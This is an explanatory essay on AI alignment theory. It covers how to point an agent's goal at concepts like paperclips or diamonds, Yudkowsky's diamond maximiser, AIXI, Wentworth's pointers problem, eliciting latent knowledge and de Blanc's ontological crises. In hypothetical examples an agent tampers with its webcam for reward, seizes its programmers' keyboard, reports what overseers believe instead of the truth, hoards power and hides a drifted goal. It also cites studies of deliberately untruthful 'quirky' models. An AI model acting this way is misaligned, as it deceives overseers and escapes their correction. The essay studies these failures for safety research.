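The word "paperclip" may refer partly to human practices and, if so, a goal about paperclips has to refer to those practices too. Thomasson's account involves people who make clips and have concepts of them, and Millikan's involves the effects that led people to keep making them. Even the function test involves paper, which is another artifact. A machine with a goal about paperclips in any of these senses would need to represent paper, makers or a history of manufacture, even if its factory contained only wire.

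The machine would also need to know the objects' history. Gelman (2013), in *Artifacts and essentialism*, argues that people's concepts of individual artifacts include their history, which is not obvious from the outside. For example, a museum may want the paperclip that once held a treaty together and reject an identical one. Likewise, inspection can't distinguish a factory clip from a wire that formed exactly the same structure by accident, so the machine would have to rely on records or on its memory of having made the clip.

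A reference to practices must also specify whose practices count, and when. Thomasson asks for a match with "some group of prior makers", and a machine that counted as a maker would soon belong to such a group. Suppose each batch of its clips is 5% shorter than the last, a small enough change for the concepts to match. After about 200 batches, the clips are a micrometre long. The designers could block this by requiring a match with the people who made paperclips before a fixed date. They would still need to decide how close the match must be, and those people never had to consider clips too small to see.

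The designers could instead stipulate what counts as a paperclip. They might specify steel wire one millimetre thick, bent into a double loop between 29 and 31 millimetres long, with enough spring to hold ten sheets of standard paper. If they replaced the last condition with a stiffness in newtons per millimetre, the specification wouldn't mention paper or people. Clips a micrometre long would fail it, and so would weak ones. The machine would probably make every clip 29 millimetres long to save wire, but designers who sincerely chose that tolerance would have no reason to complain.

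The stipulated concept differs from the ordinary one, since it excludes plastic clips and includes a wire that has the right dimensions by accident. Guengoer (2023) still offers some support for stipulating, by developing a pluralist view on which there is more than one way to group artifacts into kinds. If this view is correct, designers who define "paperclip" by shape aren't necessarily misusing the word, but they can't assume that everyone else has the same grouping in mind.

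Whether the difference matters depends on what they want. An office manager who orders clips by part number wants objects that meet a specification, and for most purposes that is enough. But if a delivery meets the specification and the clips leave rust on every page, she will send it back, because she wanted paperclips to use on documents and the specification was her attempt to describe them. A designer who wants only objects of the stipulated form, perhaps to test whether a machine can pursue any physical goal at all, has no further purpose for the clips, so the stipulation captures everything he wants even if they are rusty.

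He still has the engineering problem of tying the machine's goal to steel and wire.

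## Why is it hard to point to a concept inside an agent's world model?

Even a designer who specifies a paperclip's exact dimensions describes it in human terms, and the machine's model may contain nothing that corresponds to "steel" or "wire". The same problem arises with diamond, although its definition is much simpler. Each carbon atom in a diamond shares electrons with four others through covalent bonds.

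### The diamond maximiser

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. He counts any nucleus with six protons as carbon, however many neutrons it has. The utility function adds up time:

U = Σ tᵢ, where the sum is over all carbon atoms i and tᵢ is the time atom i spends bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

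Ten atoms that stay in a diamond for a year count as much as one atom that stays for ten years, so the machine gains nothing by destroying diamonds to make new ones. A machine that maximises the number of paperclips manufactured, by contrast, could gain by destroying old paperclips and remaking them. A reader noticed that an earlier version of the definition mistakenly required each carbon atom to be bonded to three others instead of four. A machine with that goal would have made graphite.

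Yudkowsky chose diamond to show that the complexity of human values is not the only source of difficulty. He also let the designers use unlimited computing power. In a simpler version of the problem, the machine's computer sits outside the world the machine acts on, so nothing the machine does can alter the computer, and no other agent tries to predict the machine's choices. He thought the main difficulty left in this version was ontology identification, and that nobody had solved it. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, doubted that diamond was much easier than what people really care about.

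The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* separates two things the designers may not know. They may be wrong about what carbon atoms ultimately consist of, which matters once the agent learns new physics. Or they may know exactly what diamonds are and still be unable to find what represents them in the agent's model.

### AIXI and the missing diamonds

AIXI is a mathematical description of an agent that learns about any computable environment without a built-in picture of the world. A simple version works as follows.

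1. It considers every computer program that takes its actions as input and predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get.
2. It discards the programs whose predictions have turned out wrong.
3. It gives the remaining programs more weight the shorter they are. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight proportional to 2^(−ℓ), so one that is 10 bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.
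4. It picks the action with the highest expected reward, using these weights as probabilities.

No real computer could check infinitely many programs. A variant called AIXI-tl considers only programs below a certain length that finish within a certain time, so a finite computer could run it, though the computer would have to be impractically large.

Suppose AIXI's webcam points at a jeweller's window, and the designers want to replace the reward with the number of diamonds in the world. Several programs may predict the webcam equally well. One might keep a list of objects and store a 3 for the diamonds in the window. Another might store the position of every atom without grouping atoms into objects. Arbital describes a program that simulates an entire universe, in which a civilisation evolves and finds a reason to predict the webcam. To count diamonds with that program, the designers would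 have to locate the civilisation, decode its thoughts and hope it had counted the diamonds.

The designers understand each program's output, because it has to match the webcam's signal. But nothing in AIXI determines what the rest of a program's memory represents. Agreement on every prediction doesn't settle which numbers in the memory represent diamonds, if any do, just as agreement on every true sentence in Putnam's shuffle didn't settle what the words referred to.

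The designers could settle for a goal about the webcam and reward AIXI for each frame that shows diamonds. Suppose that mining real diamonds would put them in 60% of the frames, while a small robot that takes over the webcam's cable and plays stored pictures would put them in every frame. If the robot has a 10% chance of failing completely, its expected score is still 90%, so AIXI would build the robot.

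A better sensor would make cheating harder. Animals identify sugar and fat partly with their tongues, which respond to the chemistry of food and not to its appearance. But chemists have made sweeteners that contain no sugar, and a machine that could turn planets into diamond could presumably also work out what its sensor responds to.

### Proposed ways of pointing

Part of the trouble is that AIXI accepts any program as a hypothesis. The designers could instead require hypotheses in a language they can read. One candidate is a dynamic Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects, copied for each time step. In a richer language like this, the best hypothesis might already contain diamonds as, say, category 803,844, and the designers would know where to find the list of categories.

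However, a model written in a readable language can still be hard to understand. A spreadsheet's rules are clear, yet hobbyists have built working processors out of spreadsheet cells, and someone who looked at the cells would struggle to tell what program was running. Similarly, the simplest network that predicts the webcam's images might simulate some other program that simulates the world. The designers could go further and allow only hypotheses about atoms, so that the agent can count bonds directly, but then the goal depends on their physics being right.

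If the designers could read the agent's model, they could search it for the structure of diamond. Arbital suggests looking for things made of six smaller things of one type and six of another, each bound to four similar things in a tetrahedron. The designers could repeat the search whenever the model changed. But they would need a good idea of how the model represents carbon. If it leaves out protons, a search for anything with four similar neighbours in a tetrahedron will also find silicon crystals and ordinary ice. A practical agent would probably leave out atoms too, except when it was doing chemistry. It might represent the diamond in an engagement ring as a hard, shiny object worth £2,000. The search would then miss that diamond, but it might find a chemist's computer simulation of one.

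Another proposal is to define diamonds as whatever caused a set of pictures. This resembles Putnam's idea that "water" refers to whatever is the same liquid as certain samples. If the designers show the agent 1,000 photographs of diamonds, the causes include the stones, but also the light that reached the lens, the camera, and the person who chose the photographs. The designers could rule out some of these candidates by adding pictures of glass imitations labeled "not diamond", but this would not rule out "whatever makes this person write 'diamond'", because that fits every label, including any mistakes.

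The article credits Christiano with a stranger objection, in which a distant superintelligence runs many simulations of the agent and shows each one the same photographs. If the agent thinks there are 999 simulated copies for every real one and can't tell which it is, it should be 99.9% confident that a simulator caused its pictures. The superintelligence could then choose what "the cause of these pictures" refers to.

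When a definition has several possible matches, the agent could ask its programmers which one they meant. But its goal would then have to refer to the programmers, who are harder to define than diamonds. If it identifies them by the messages from a certain keyboard, it has a reason to take control of the keyboard. The programmers could instead inspect the model themselves and mark the diamonds, but they might have to do it again after every major change to the model. According to Arbital, this could still work in practice for a system whose representation changes slowly enough for people to follow.

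A commenter on the article objected that the problem arises only because of the choice of example. The commenter argued that diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition into the agent by hand, which everyone agrees won't work for more complicated goals. A realistic agent would instead learn what words refer to from experience, as children do, and whatever mechanism it used to learn "programmer" could update the concept when it learned new physics. The commenter seems right about hand-written definitions, but the agent would learn the word "diamond" from observations and human labels, so its designers would still need to know whether it had learned to recognise diamonds or to predict the labels. The commenter also agreed that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

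### Wentworth's pointers problem

Designers rarely want diamonds for their own sake, and Wentworth considered what happens when an AI tries to act on what a person values. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he represents the person as an agent who chooses actions to maximise

E[u(X)],

where X stands for the variables in her own model of the world and E for the expected value according to that model. Most of these variables are latent. If she wants her brother abroad to be happy, cheerful letters are evidence of what she wants, but she doesn't want the letters to be cheerful while he is miserable. She may also care about strangers whom she will never meet or think about individually. No amount of data would let her observe everything that her utility function depends on.

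Some variables in a person's world model may not correspond to anything in the world. She may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for an AI to help. Wentworth therefore asks which functions of which variables, in the world or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in her model. He also asks what "correspond" means, since an AI cannot begin to learn what she values without an answer. He called this problem the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time.

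He shows how an apparently sensible procedure could fail for this reason. An AI shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of the worlds, a government is secretly killing thousands of people. The viewers give a low rank to these worlds when a news photograph shows the mass graves, but otherwise they don't notice the killings. The AI may conclude that people want killings to stay out of the news.

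People could rank the AI's possible actions without pictures, but they would then have to predict each action's results. Their models of the world may be too inaccurate for this, or may not include the action at all. A medieval farmer could not rank proposals for genetic engineering by their effects on things he cares about, because he would not understand the proposals.

The AI may make bad predictions if it plans with the person's model, but its own more accurate model may not contain the variables that her utility function takes as inputs.

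Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name for the problem, replied that nobody should impose a general method of translation from outside. If an AI believed the moon was made of cheese, a person who didn't trust that belief would not want the AI to plan around it, however well it understood her goals. The AI should instead start from the beliefs that people would endorse on reflection. If they would endorse trusting its scientific model, it can use that model. People have also valued things that turned out not to exist, and the AI could learn how they think such cases should be handled.

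Demski's proposal gives a sensible answer for the ghost believer, who might decide that she cared about her late grandmother's wishes rather than about ghosts. But nobody directly observes what people would endorse on reflection either, so the AI has to find that in its model too. Wentworth was more hopeful about ordinary categories such as trees, because any mind that studies the Earth could notice what trees have in common. In later work on natural latents, he tries to establish when two minds' models must both contain such a pattern in a form that can be translated between them.

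### The guarded diamond

By 2021, the usual candidate for a powerful AI was a trained neural network rather than AIXI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, restated the problem for such networks. It describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and robotic equipment, which it controls in ways too complicated for its owners to follow.

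1. A neural network called the predictor takes the camera's recent video and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People look at predicted videos and say which ones look good.
3. The AI searches for actions that lead to good-looking videos and carries them out.

Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the predictor predicts that the camera will still show a diamond because somebody has put a picture in front of it, something in the predictor must represent the picture. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means training a system to report such facts. The owners could then ask whether the diamond would still be there after a plan was carried out, and reject the plan if the answer was no, without understanding how the plan worked.

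The obvious method is to attach a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions. The owners train it on situations simple enough for people to answer with confidence, and hope that it answers the hard questions honestly too. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator puts what the predictor represents into human terms. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, and the translator would check the points inside the vault for a diamond. A human simulator reports what a person who watched the video would believe.

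| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief leaves a fake that nobody could detect | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include only cases like those in the first two rows, because nobody could label the third correctly. Neither reporter makes errors on these cases, so the data gives no reason to prefer either. But if the people labelling the data get 100 of 10,000 labels wrong, an accurate translator disagrees with 100 labels and a perfect human simulator disagrees with none, so training favours the simulator.

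### Better data and added penalties

Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution through a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes how it could fail. The builder might ask a human operator to fool the people watching the video, then use the operator's own answers as labels. An operator who exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera knows which one she used, even if the observers never think of it. But a reporter could match her labels by simulating an observer who checks all hundred. That reporter would still fail to detect tampering that relied on physics no human knew.

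The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people more physics, or search for the additions to human knowledge that best predict the video. The breaker replies that, in the worst case, the best predictive model contains no variable for diamonds or thieves. People who adopted it could predict every pixel and still not be able to tell whether the diamond was in the vault.

If the data can't separate the two reporters, the training process could penalise some feature of the simulator. Christiano and colleagues found a way each penalty they considered in detail could fail.

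| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A simulator has to contain a model of the whole human | Translation grows more complex as the predictor grows, but the model of the human stays the same size |
| Computation time | The predictor has already done much of the translator's work | With a huge predictor, looking up the answer may take longer than simulating a human |
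| Reliance on late stages of the predictor's computation | A simulator needs the finished video | If a thief has already fixed the camera, the predictor may work out what people will believe before it works out whether he takes the diamond |
| Working with many different predictors | A translator fits one predictor, while a simulator needs only the video | A simulator could recognise the intended predictor and answer nonsense for all others |
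| Inconsistent answers across cases | A simulator may report tampering in one case and deny it in a nearly identical one | A reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent |

They thought the penalty on computation time was more promising than their earlier ideas, because a well-chosen set of training questions might make simulation slow enough for the penalty to work. The game also eliminates a method if anyone can imagine a single way it fails, however unlikely that failure is with real networks. The three researchers defend this strict standard by arguing that a method that works for today's systems could break down with little warning when systems become much more capable.

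They hoped in 2021 for significant progress within a year. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) found that the field still had no precise formal statement of the problem, and they supplied one in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They use causal influence diagrams, in which arrows connect features of the world, an agent's decisions and the score it receives. In their main example, an AI reads measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measurements, but nobody recorded whether the sun shone. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score, because the developers cannot reward an answer for matching a fact they didn't observe.

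Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. Developers can score answers only with a procedure that uses what they observe. An agent that predicts the result of this procedure does as well as an honest one, so a method based only on performance is not guaranteed to avoid it. The theorem doesn't show that dishonest agents are likely, and Friedl and colleagues also give conditions under which correct feedback rewards honest answers. Nor does the theorem rule out methods that examine how the agent arrives at its answers.

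### How far could an automatic method go?

Some researchers who responded to the Alignment Research Center's request for feedback suspected that no automatic method could work, even with access to the predictor's computation. They asked for two guarantees. The reporter must never say "yes" when the true answer is "no", though it may say "no" when the true answer is "yes". It must also say "yes" in at least one case beyond the easy ones that people can label.

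Their argument then goes as follows.

1. Train a reporter on the easy cases, E₀. It correctly says "yes" in some new case.
2. Add the new "yes" cases to the data to get a larger set, E₁, and train another predictor and reporter.
3. Repeat this, so that E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ and so on. Each reporter's "yes" is reliable, so the combined data stay free of errors.
4. If it is always possible to find a predictor that computes something useful about the cases that remain, the process can stop only when it has covered every case.

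Such a method would therefore extend a concept to situations nobody had foreseen. Suppose a surgical robot could turn a dog into its mirror image. All the organs would look healthy, but the dog would starve, because the molecules in its food would have the wrong handedness for its body. If a machine did the same to a diamond, the owner wouldn't care. The critics argue that a method would need information about what people value about dogs to stop extending "healthy" at the right point. The training data contained only answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where this information would come from.

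Several readers replied that the set of cases changes halfway through the argument. It begins with questions that have a definite answer in every case, and ends with cases where the question's meaning is unclear. If the diamond had been ground to dust, a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and the AI could choose only plans that led to a clear "yes". The cases that matter for the vault are those where the diamond is unambiguously present or absent but people can't tell which, and there may be many of them. Another reader noted that the assumption in the last step becomes stronger as the set of cases grows. If the conclusion seems absurd, perhaps useful predictors don't exist for all those cases.

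The critics answered that a reporter would need to know people's values to recognise which cases were ambiguous. That worry is fair for the dog, because the right answer to "is it healthy?" depends on what the owner hopes to learn. It applies less to whether a stone is on a pedestal. The critics also acknowledged that they had no formal proof of impossibility and no proof that their process would ever reach the end.

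### Reading answers from internal states

Researchers have tried to read what real language models represent, mostly with probes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines these as small classifiers that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger model without changing that model. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way from its input to its output. The simplest probe gives each activation a weight and computes

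p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))),

where x is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training finds the w and b that best separate statements labelled true from statements labelled false. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far a statement lies along it.

Burns and colleagues (2022) built a probe without labels by looking for a direction along which a statement and its negation receive probabilities that add up to 1. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) counts such results as evidence that models often represent relevant facts before they express them reliably. But a person's false beliefs can also satisfy this condition, so it can't by itself distinguish what is true from what people think.

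In 2023, Alex Mallen, Nora Belrose and colleagues tested whether probes could recover correct answers from a language model that represents them but gives wrong ones. They made "quirky" models that answered questions with systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

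The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the score were 0.95 without Bob and 0.55 with him, recovering 89% of the gap would raise it to about 0.91. On questions harder than those in its training data, the probe recovered 75%. A separate method, which flagged unusual internal activity, detected untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

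These are good results, and the test on harder questions resembles the step from easy cases to hard ones in ELK. *Split Personality Training* (2026) also cites the quirky models as evidence that probes can recover correct answers when a model's output is wrong. But the researchers had introduced the errors themselves, and they could check the answers to even the hardest questions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a probe would work on facts that no human could label.

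The later paper *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) examines whether directions for truth carry over to logically transformed statements and to question answering, and reports reasonable generalisation from limited labelled data. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it, as in the party game Taboo. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers recovered the word both by questioning the model and by examining its internals. Their tools included the logit lens, which reads an intermediate layer's activations as a prediction of the next word, and the sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into simpler components. Cywiński and colleagues call this a proof of concept. They were looking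 for a single word that they already knew, whereas the owners of the vault need a fact about the world that they don't know.

Role-playing bears more directly on the difference between a translator and a human simulator, because a model that plays a historical character may have to represent what people of that time believed. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses probes trained on plain true and false statements. On new statements in a chat format, the probes ranked true above false with a score of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) and 0.99 for Qwen 3 (8 billion). Probes trained and tested in the same format score up to about 0.98, so the change of format did little harm.

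The researchers also trained a probe to distinguish falsehoods that people of an era believed from those they did not. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for truth. This suggests that these models represent what is true separately from what people once believed, so a reporter could in principle read one without the other. The result doesn't show which of them ordinary training would find. The researchers warn that a truth probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is, and for most statements whose truth people can check, truth coincides with coherence and likelihood.

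Other researchers train the language model itself to reveal what it represents. *Split Personality Training* gives a model a second persona that reports on the model's internal states, instead of training an external network to decode them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each one is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. If the training works as intended, the model learns how answers change as evaluators miss less, and extrapolates beyond the best human evaluator. But all the evaluators in training will have missed the undetectable fake, so the data contain no example of the answer that the vault's owners need.

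## What happens to a goal when the agent's world model changes?

Suppose the vault's owners find the part of the predictor that represents the diamond, and make the AI's goal depend on that part. If the AI keeps learning, it may later adopt a model that has no such part. An agent is in an ontological crisis when its goal uses terms that its new model of the world doesn't contain.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and must keep a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the programmers can define the goal in terms of atoms. The agent then replaces classical physics with quantum physics, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, even though the formula for the goal needs their speeds.

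A goal about sense data would avoid the crisis, because changing the model doesn't change the sensors, but de Blanc wants the goal to be about the room itself. Designers could also forbid the agent from changing its model, but then it could not learn much.

### Translating the goal

De Blanc keeps the old utility function and translates the new model's states into the old model's. Let φ(t | s) be the probability that state s in the new model corresponds to state t in the old one. The value of s is then

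U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t), where the sum runs over all old states t.

If s has a 70% chance of corresponding to an old state worth 10 and a 30% chance of corresponding to one worth nothing, s is worth 7.

The hard part is finding φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models and not on how anyone has labelled their states. Both models describe the same world, so he expects their structures to be similar. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states, in which each action leads from one state to another with some probability and each state produces observations with some probability. A good translation should let either model do the other's work:

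1. Take a state in the new model and use φ to translate it into old states.
2. Use the old model to predict what an action will lead to.
3. Translate the prediction back with a second map. De Blanc calls this map φ⁻¹, although it may not exactly undo φ.
4. Compare the result with what the new model predicts directly.
5. Do the same in the other direction, and also compare the observations that the two models predict.

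He measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is a penalty for using the distribution Q when the true distribution is P:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ pᵢ × log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ).

If the new model predicts an outcome with certainty and the translated prediction gives it a probability of 50%, the penalty is 1 bit. At 25% it is 2 bits, and at 0% it is infinite. Writing T^x for a model's table of transitions under action x and A for its table of observations, de Blanc chooses the two maps that minimise

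Σₓ [D(T₁^x ‖ φ⁻¹T₀^xφ) + D(T₀^x ‖ φT₁^xφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one, and each D adds up the penalties for all starting states.

### Four cells become five

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right end. The agent can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

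Intuitively, the agent should now stand at the new right end. De Blanc allows that there might be a weak case for the cell next to it, because the corridor is longer than the agent thought. His program searched for the best maps by hill-climbing. It started from random numbers and kept making small changes that reduced the total penalty. The best of ten runs gave the translation below. The last column shows the result of applying the same translation to a different goal, standing in the third old cell.

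| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

All the value goes to the new right end, as intuition suggests. This case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end, and both models predict the same observations there. An agent that wanted to be in old cell 3 would go to new cell 4, and would count the middle cell as half a success. It is hard to say whether that is right.

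The translated predictions are also rough. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, it always arrives in cell 4. But the old model, with its input and output translated, gives cell 4 a probability of only 36% and the end cell about 50%. A four-state model can't approximate a five-state one very well, but the translation of the goal still succeeds because the end cells are distinctive.

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for finite models with the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. Even with nine states in total, the search found several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though better ones exist. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and replaced sensors.

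In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an early online discussion of the paper, readers raised other doubts. One thought it premature to look for algorithms when the choice of an ontology raises so many unsolved philosophical problems. Another asked why de Blanc chose the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't symmetric. If a coin is fair and someone expects heads 90% of the time, the penalty is 0.74 bits, but if the coin lands heads 90% of the time and they think it is fair, the penalty is 0.53 bits. De Blanc always treats a model's own prediction as the true distribution, so a translation that rules out something the model expects does much worse than one that is only vague. This choice may be sensible, but he doesn't argue for it.

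A third critic questioned whether the agent would want the translated goal even if φ were perfect. Imagine a robot that believes there are ten positions on a line, numbered 0 to 9, and gets utility equal to its position. It then learns that there are really 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99, and that each old position covers ten new ones. Under the translated goal, positions 90 to 99 are all worth 9, so the robot stops at 90. If it wanted to get as far along the line as possible, it should go on to 99. A map that shifts its probabilities gradually from one old position to the next would smooth out some of the jumps in utility. But whether the robot should go on depends on whether it wanted to reach the far end or only the last tenth of the line, and its old utility function is consistent with both.

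The same critic proposed giving the robot preferences about utility functions, for instance that nearby states should have similar values. The designers would then have to choose those preferences as well as the goal. *Extension & Universality* (2015) suggests a simpler test, that an agent should accept a change of ontology only if its best choices stay the same when translated back into its old terms. For example, someone fitting a line to data would accept an extra variable if it reduced the errors by her old standard, but she would have no reason to change that standard. The author admits that the test is not yet precise.

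### An agent that cannot change its ontology

De Blanc's agent changes its model and then has to repair its goal, but other agents cannot change their ontology. One hypothetical example is a version of AIXI, the theoretical agent that treats computer programs as hypotheses. Its designers know about atoms but not what atoms consist of, and they allow only hypotheses in which the universe is a collection of classical atoms. Each atom has a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms bonded to it. The designers can therefore write a utility function that counts carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. They also supply a fixed rule that converts the simulated light falling on a simulated webcam into the picture the agent should expect.

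The agent then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics, and reasons as follows.

1. Ordinary laboratory equipment made of classical atoms would not produce these results.
2. The agent can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses include parts of atoms.
3. Classical atoms can form a computer, though, and a computer can simulate quantum physics.
4. The simplest remaining hypothesis is that somewhere there is an enormous computer made of classical atoms, which simulates a quantum world and controls what the webcam shows.
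5. The utility function still works, and it counts the carbon atoms in the universe that contains the computer. A diamond in a jeweller's window is only data in the simulation, so it is worth nothing.

The agent never revises its goal. It tries to make diamonds in the outer universe, and it isn't obvious what it would do in ours as a result.

An agent that gives quantum universes a probability of zero behaves the same as a second agent that believes in quantum physics as firmly as any physicist but cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon, meaning carbon atoms that have no parts. The second agent's utility function gives every quantum universe the same value, say 0. Suppose it thinks there is one chance in a million that the universe consists of classical atoms, and that in such a universe plan A would yield 10 diamonds and plan B 30. Its expected utilities are 0.00001 for A and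 0.00003 for B, so it chooses B. The first agent's are 10 and 30, so it also chooses B. The two will always choose alike if they agree about what would happen in atomic universes and no plan affects how likely such universes are.

The second agent has almost no hope of getting what it wants, but it could still be dangerous. Its choices affect its utility only in the unlikely case where it can succeed, so it plans entirely for that case. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to move a speck of dust on a distant planet that probably doesn't exist might still gather as much power as it could, in case the planet does exist.

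One commenter has pointed out that such failures are not crises in de Blanc's sense. If designers specify an agent's utility function and its prior (the probabilities it starts with) in the same ontology, the agent can never abandon that ontology. It will either become increasingly confused or model new observations in the old terms, as the atomic agent does. The utility function still applies either way, though it may no longer match what the designers intended. This seems right about agents like AIXI, but it doesn't help anyone who wants diamonds, since an agent can fail to make them without having a crisis.

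### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

People who learned nuclear physics would probably tell the atomic agent that a carbon atom is a six-proton nucleus and its electrons, and that bonding is the sharing of electrons. Rebinding means attaching the terms of an old utility function to parts of a new model in this way. This is easy for someone who already knows the new physics, but designers need a rule that works for discoveries nobody has made yet.

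Such a rule would have to deal with isotopes. Atomic physics has one type of carbon, while nuclear physics has several. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon-12, so it is heavier, and half of any sample decays into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, but it forms the same bonds. The old utility function doesn't determine whether a carbon-14 atom bonded to four other carbon atoms counts as diamond, because whoever wrote it couldn't tell the two isotopes apart. A rule that picks out whatever behaves like carbon in the old model, as de Blanc's does, would probably include carbon-14, while a rule that keeps only whatever made up nearly all the old samples would exclude it.

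Either rule fits everything the designers said, so choosing between them means deciding what the agent will value. Saying that "carbon" refers to whatever has the same nature as the samples doesn't settle the choice, because nearly all the samples had both six protons and six neutrons. Yudkowsky could include every isotope in his definition of diamond only because he already knew about isotopes.

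Relativity raises the same difficulty for an agent that maximises pleasure over time. In Newton's physics all clocks run at the same rate, but in Einstein's a fast traveller's clock runs slow compared with clocks on Earth. If a woman is happy for 50 years by her own clock while travelling at 99% of the speed of light, about 350 years pass on Earth. The agent's goal doesn't specify which clock to use. An agent that measured pleasure by Earth's clocks might send happy people off at enormous speed, while one that used the travellers' clocks, up to some fixed date on Earth, might forbid them to move.

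People face this kind of question about chimpanzees. Our concern for persons developed around whole human minds, and we have since learned that minds depend on many parts and abilities. Chimpanzees have a brain architecture similar to ours, with a smaller frontal cortex. They show empathy and work out means to ends, but don't use recursive language, in which phrases can contain other phrases. Two people can agree on all of this and still disagree about how much to care about chimpanzees. If one of them redefines "person" in terms of brain regions, her definition determines whether chimpanzees count as persons, even if she wasn't thinking of them when she wrote it.

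Designers could first work out how an agent should rebind "carbon" if there were only one isotope, and then teach it to notice doubtful cases such as carbon-14 and ask its programmers about them. This is probably the safest approach for cases the agent can recognise as doubtful. But if its new model contains only quantum fields, the agent has to rebind "programmer" before it can ask its programmers.

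A commenter on *A sketch of a value learning sovereign* mentions ways to avoid ontology identification by defining everything in terms of human behaviour. Behaviour is easier to observe than what people value, but the agent still has to identify people in its new world model.

### How people cope

Pärnpuu compares the problem to that of a devout Christian who loses her faith. The Christian helps the poor, goes to church every Sunday and has chosen a job that the Bible approves of. When she comes to believe that the Bible is an ordinary book, these goals lose their basis. She may still want to help the poor, and may now justify this by a theory of the common good. Pärnpuu takes ontology identification to mean matching the new world model with the old goals that are still desirable.

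But an agent can judge what is "still desirable" only by a standard that survived the change. The woman has one, since she also feels sympathy for poor people and has friends who expect her to help. Pärnpuu makes a similar point about stealing. Someone might avoid it because he has been robbed, dislikes dishonesty and fears the police, and if he loses one of these reasons, he will probably still not steal. The temperature agent has only a formula about atoms, so it has no way to tell which parts of the formula were important.

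Most people who learn physics don't translate their goals into its terms. A nurse who learns that her patients consist of quantum fields does not work out which states of the fields are painful. She keeps her everyday concepts and uses physics when it helps her predict something, such as how an X-ray will turn out. Her desires developed together with her ordinary ways of representing people, and a description in terms of atoms may not move her. Some people conclude from such descriptions that nothing matters, which is a little like the atomic agent treating real diamonds as worthless because they are made of smaller things.

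One could build a machine that behaves like the nurse by letting it make predictions with any model but requiring it to assign value only in its original concepts. It would then need to translate the predicted result of each plan into those concepts, which is what de Blanc's φ does. The nurse does this easily in familiar cases but is unsure in unfamiliar ones, such as whether an exact copy of her patient would be the same person.

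An ontological crisis may be most dangerous when it changes an agent's goal only slightly. LessWrong's entry on ontological crises considers an AI that loses all ability to understand the world and so poses no threat. This seems unlikely, since an agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better. If the goal changes completely, people might notice the agent's strange behaviour, unless the agent is clever enough to hide it. An agent whose goal has changed a little could behave well for years before anyone noticed the change.

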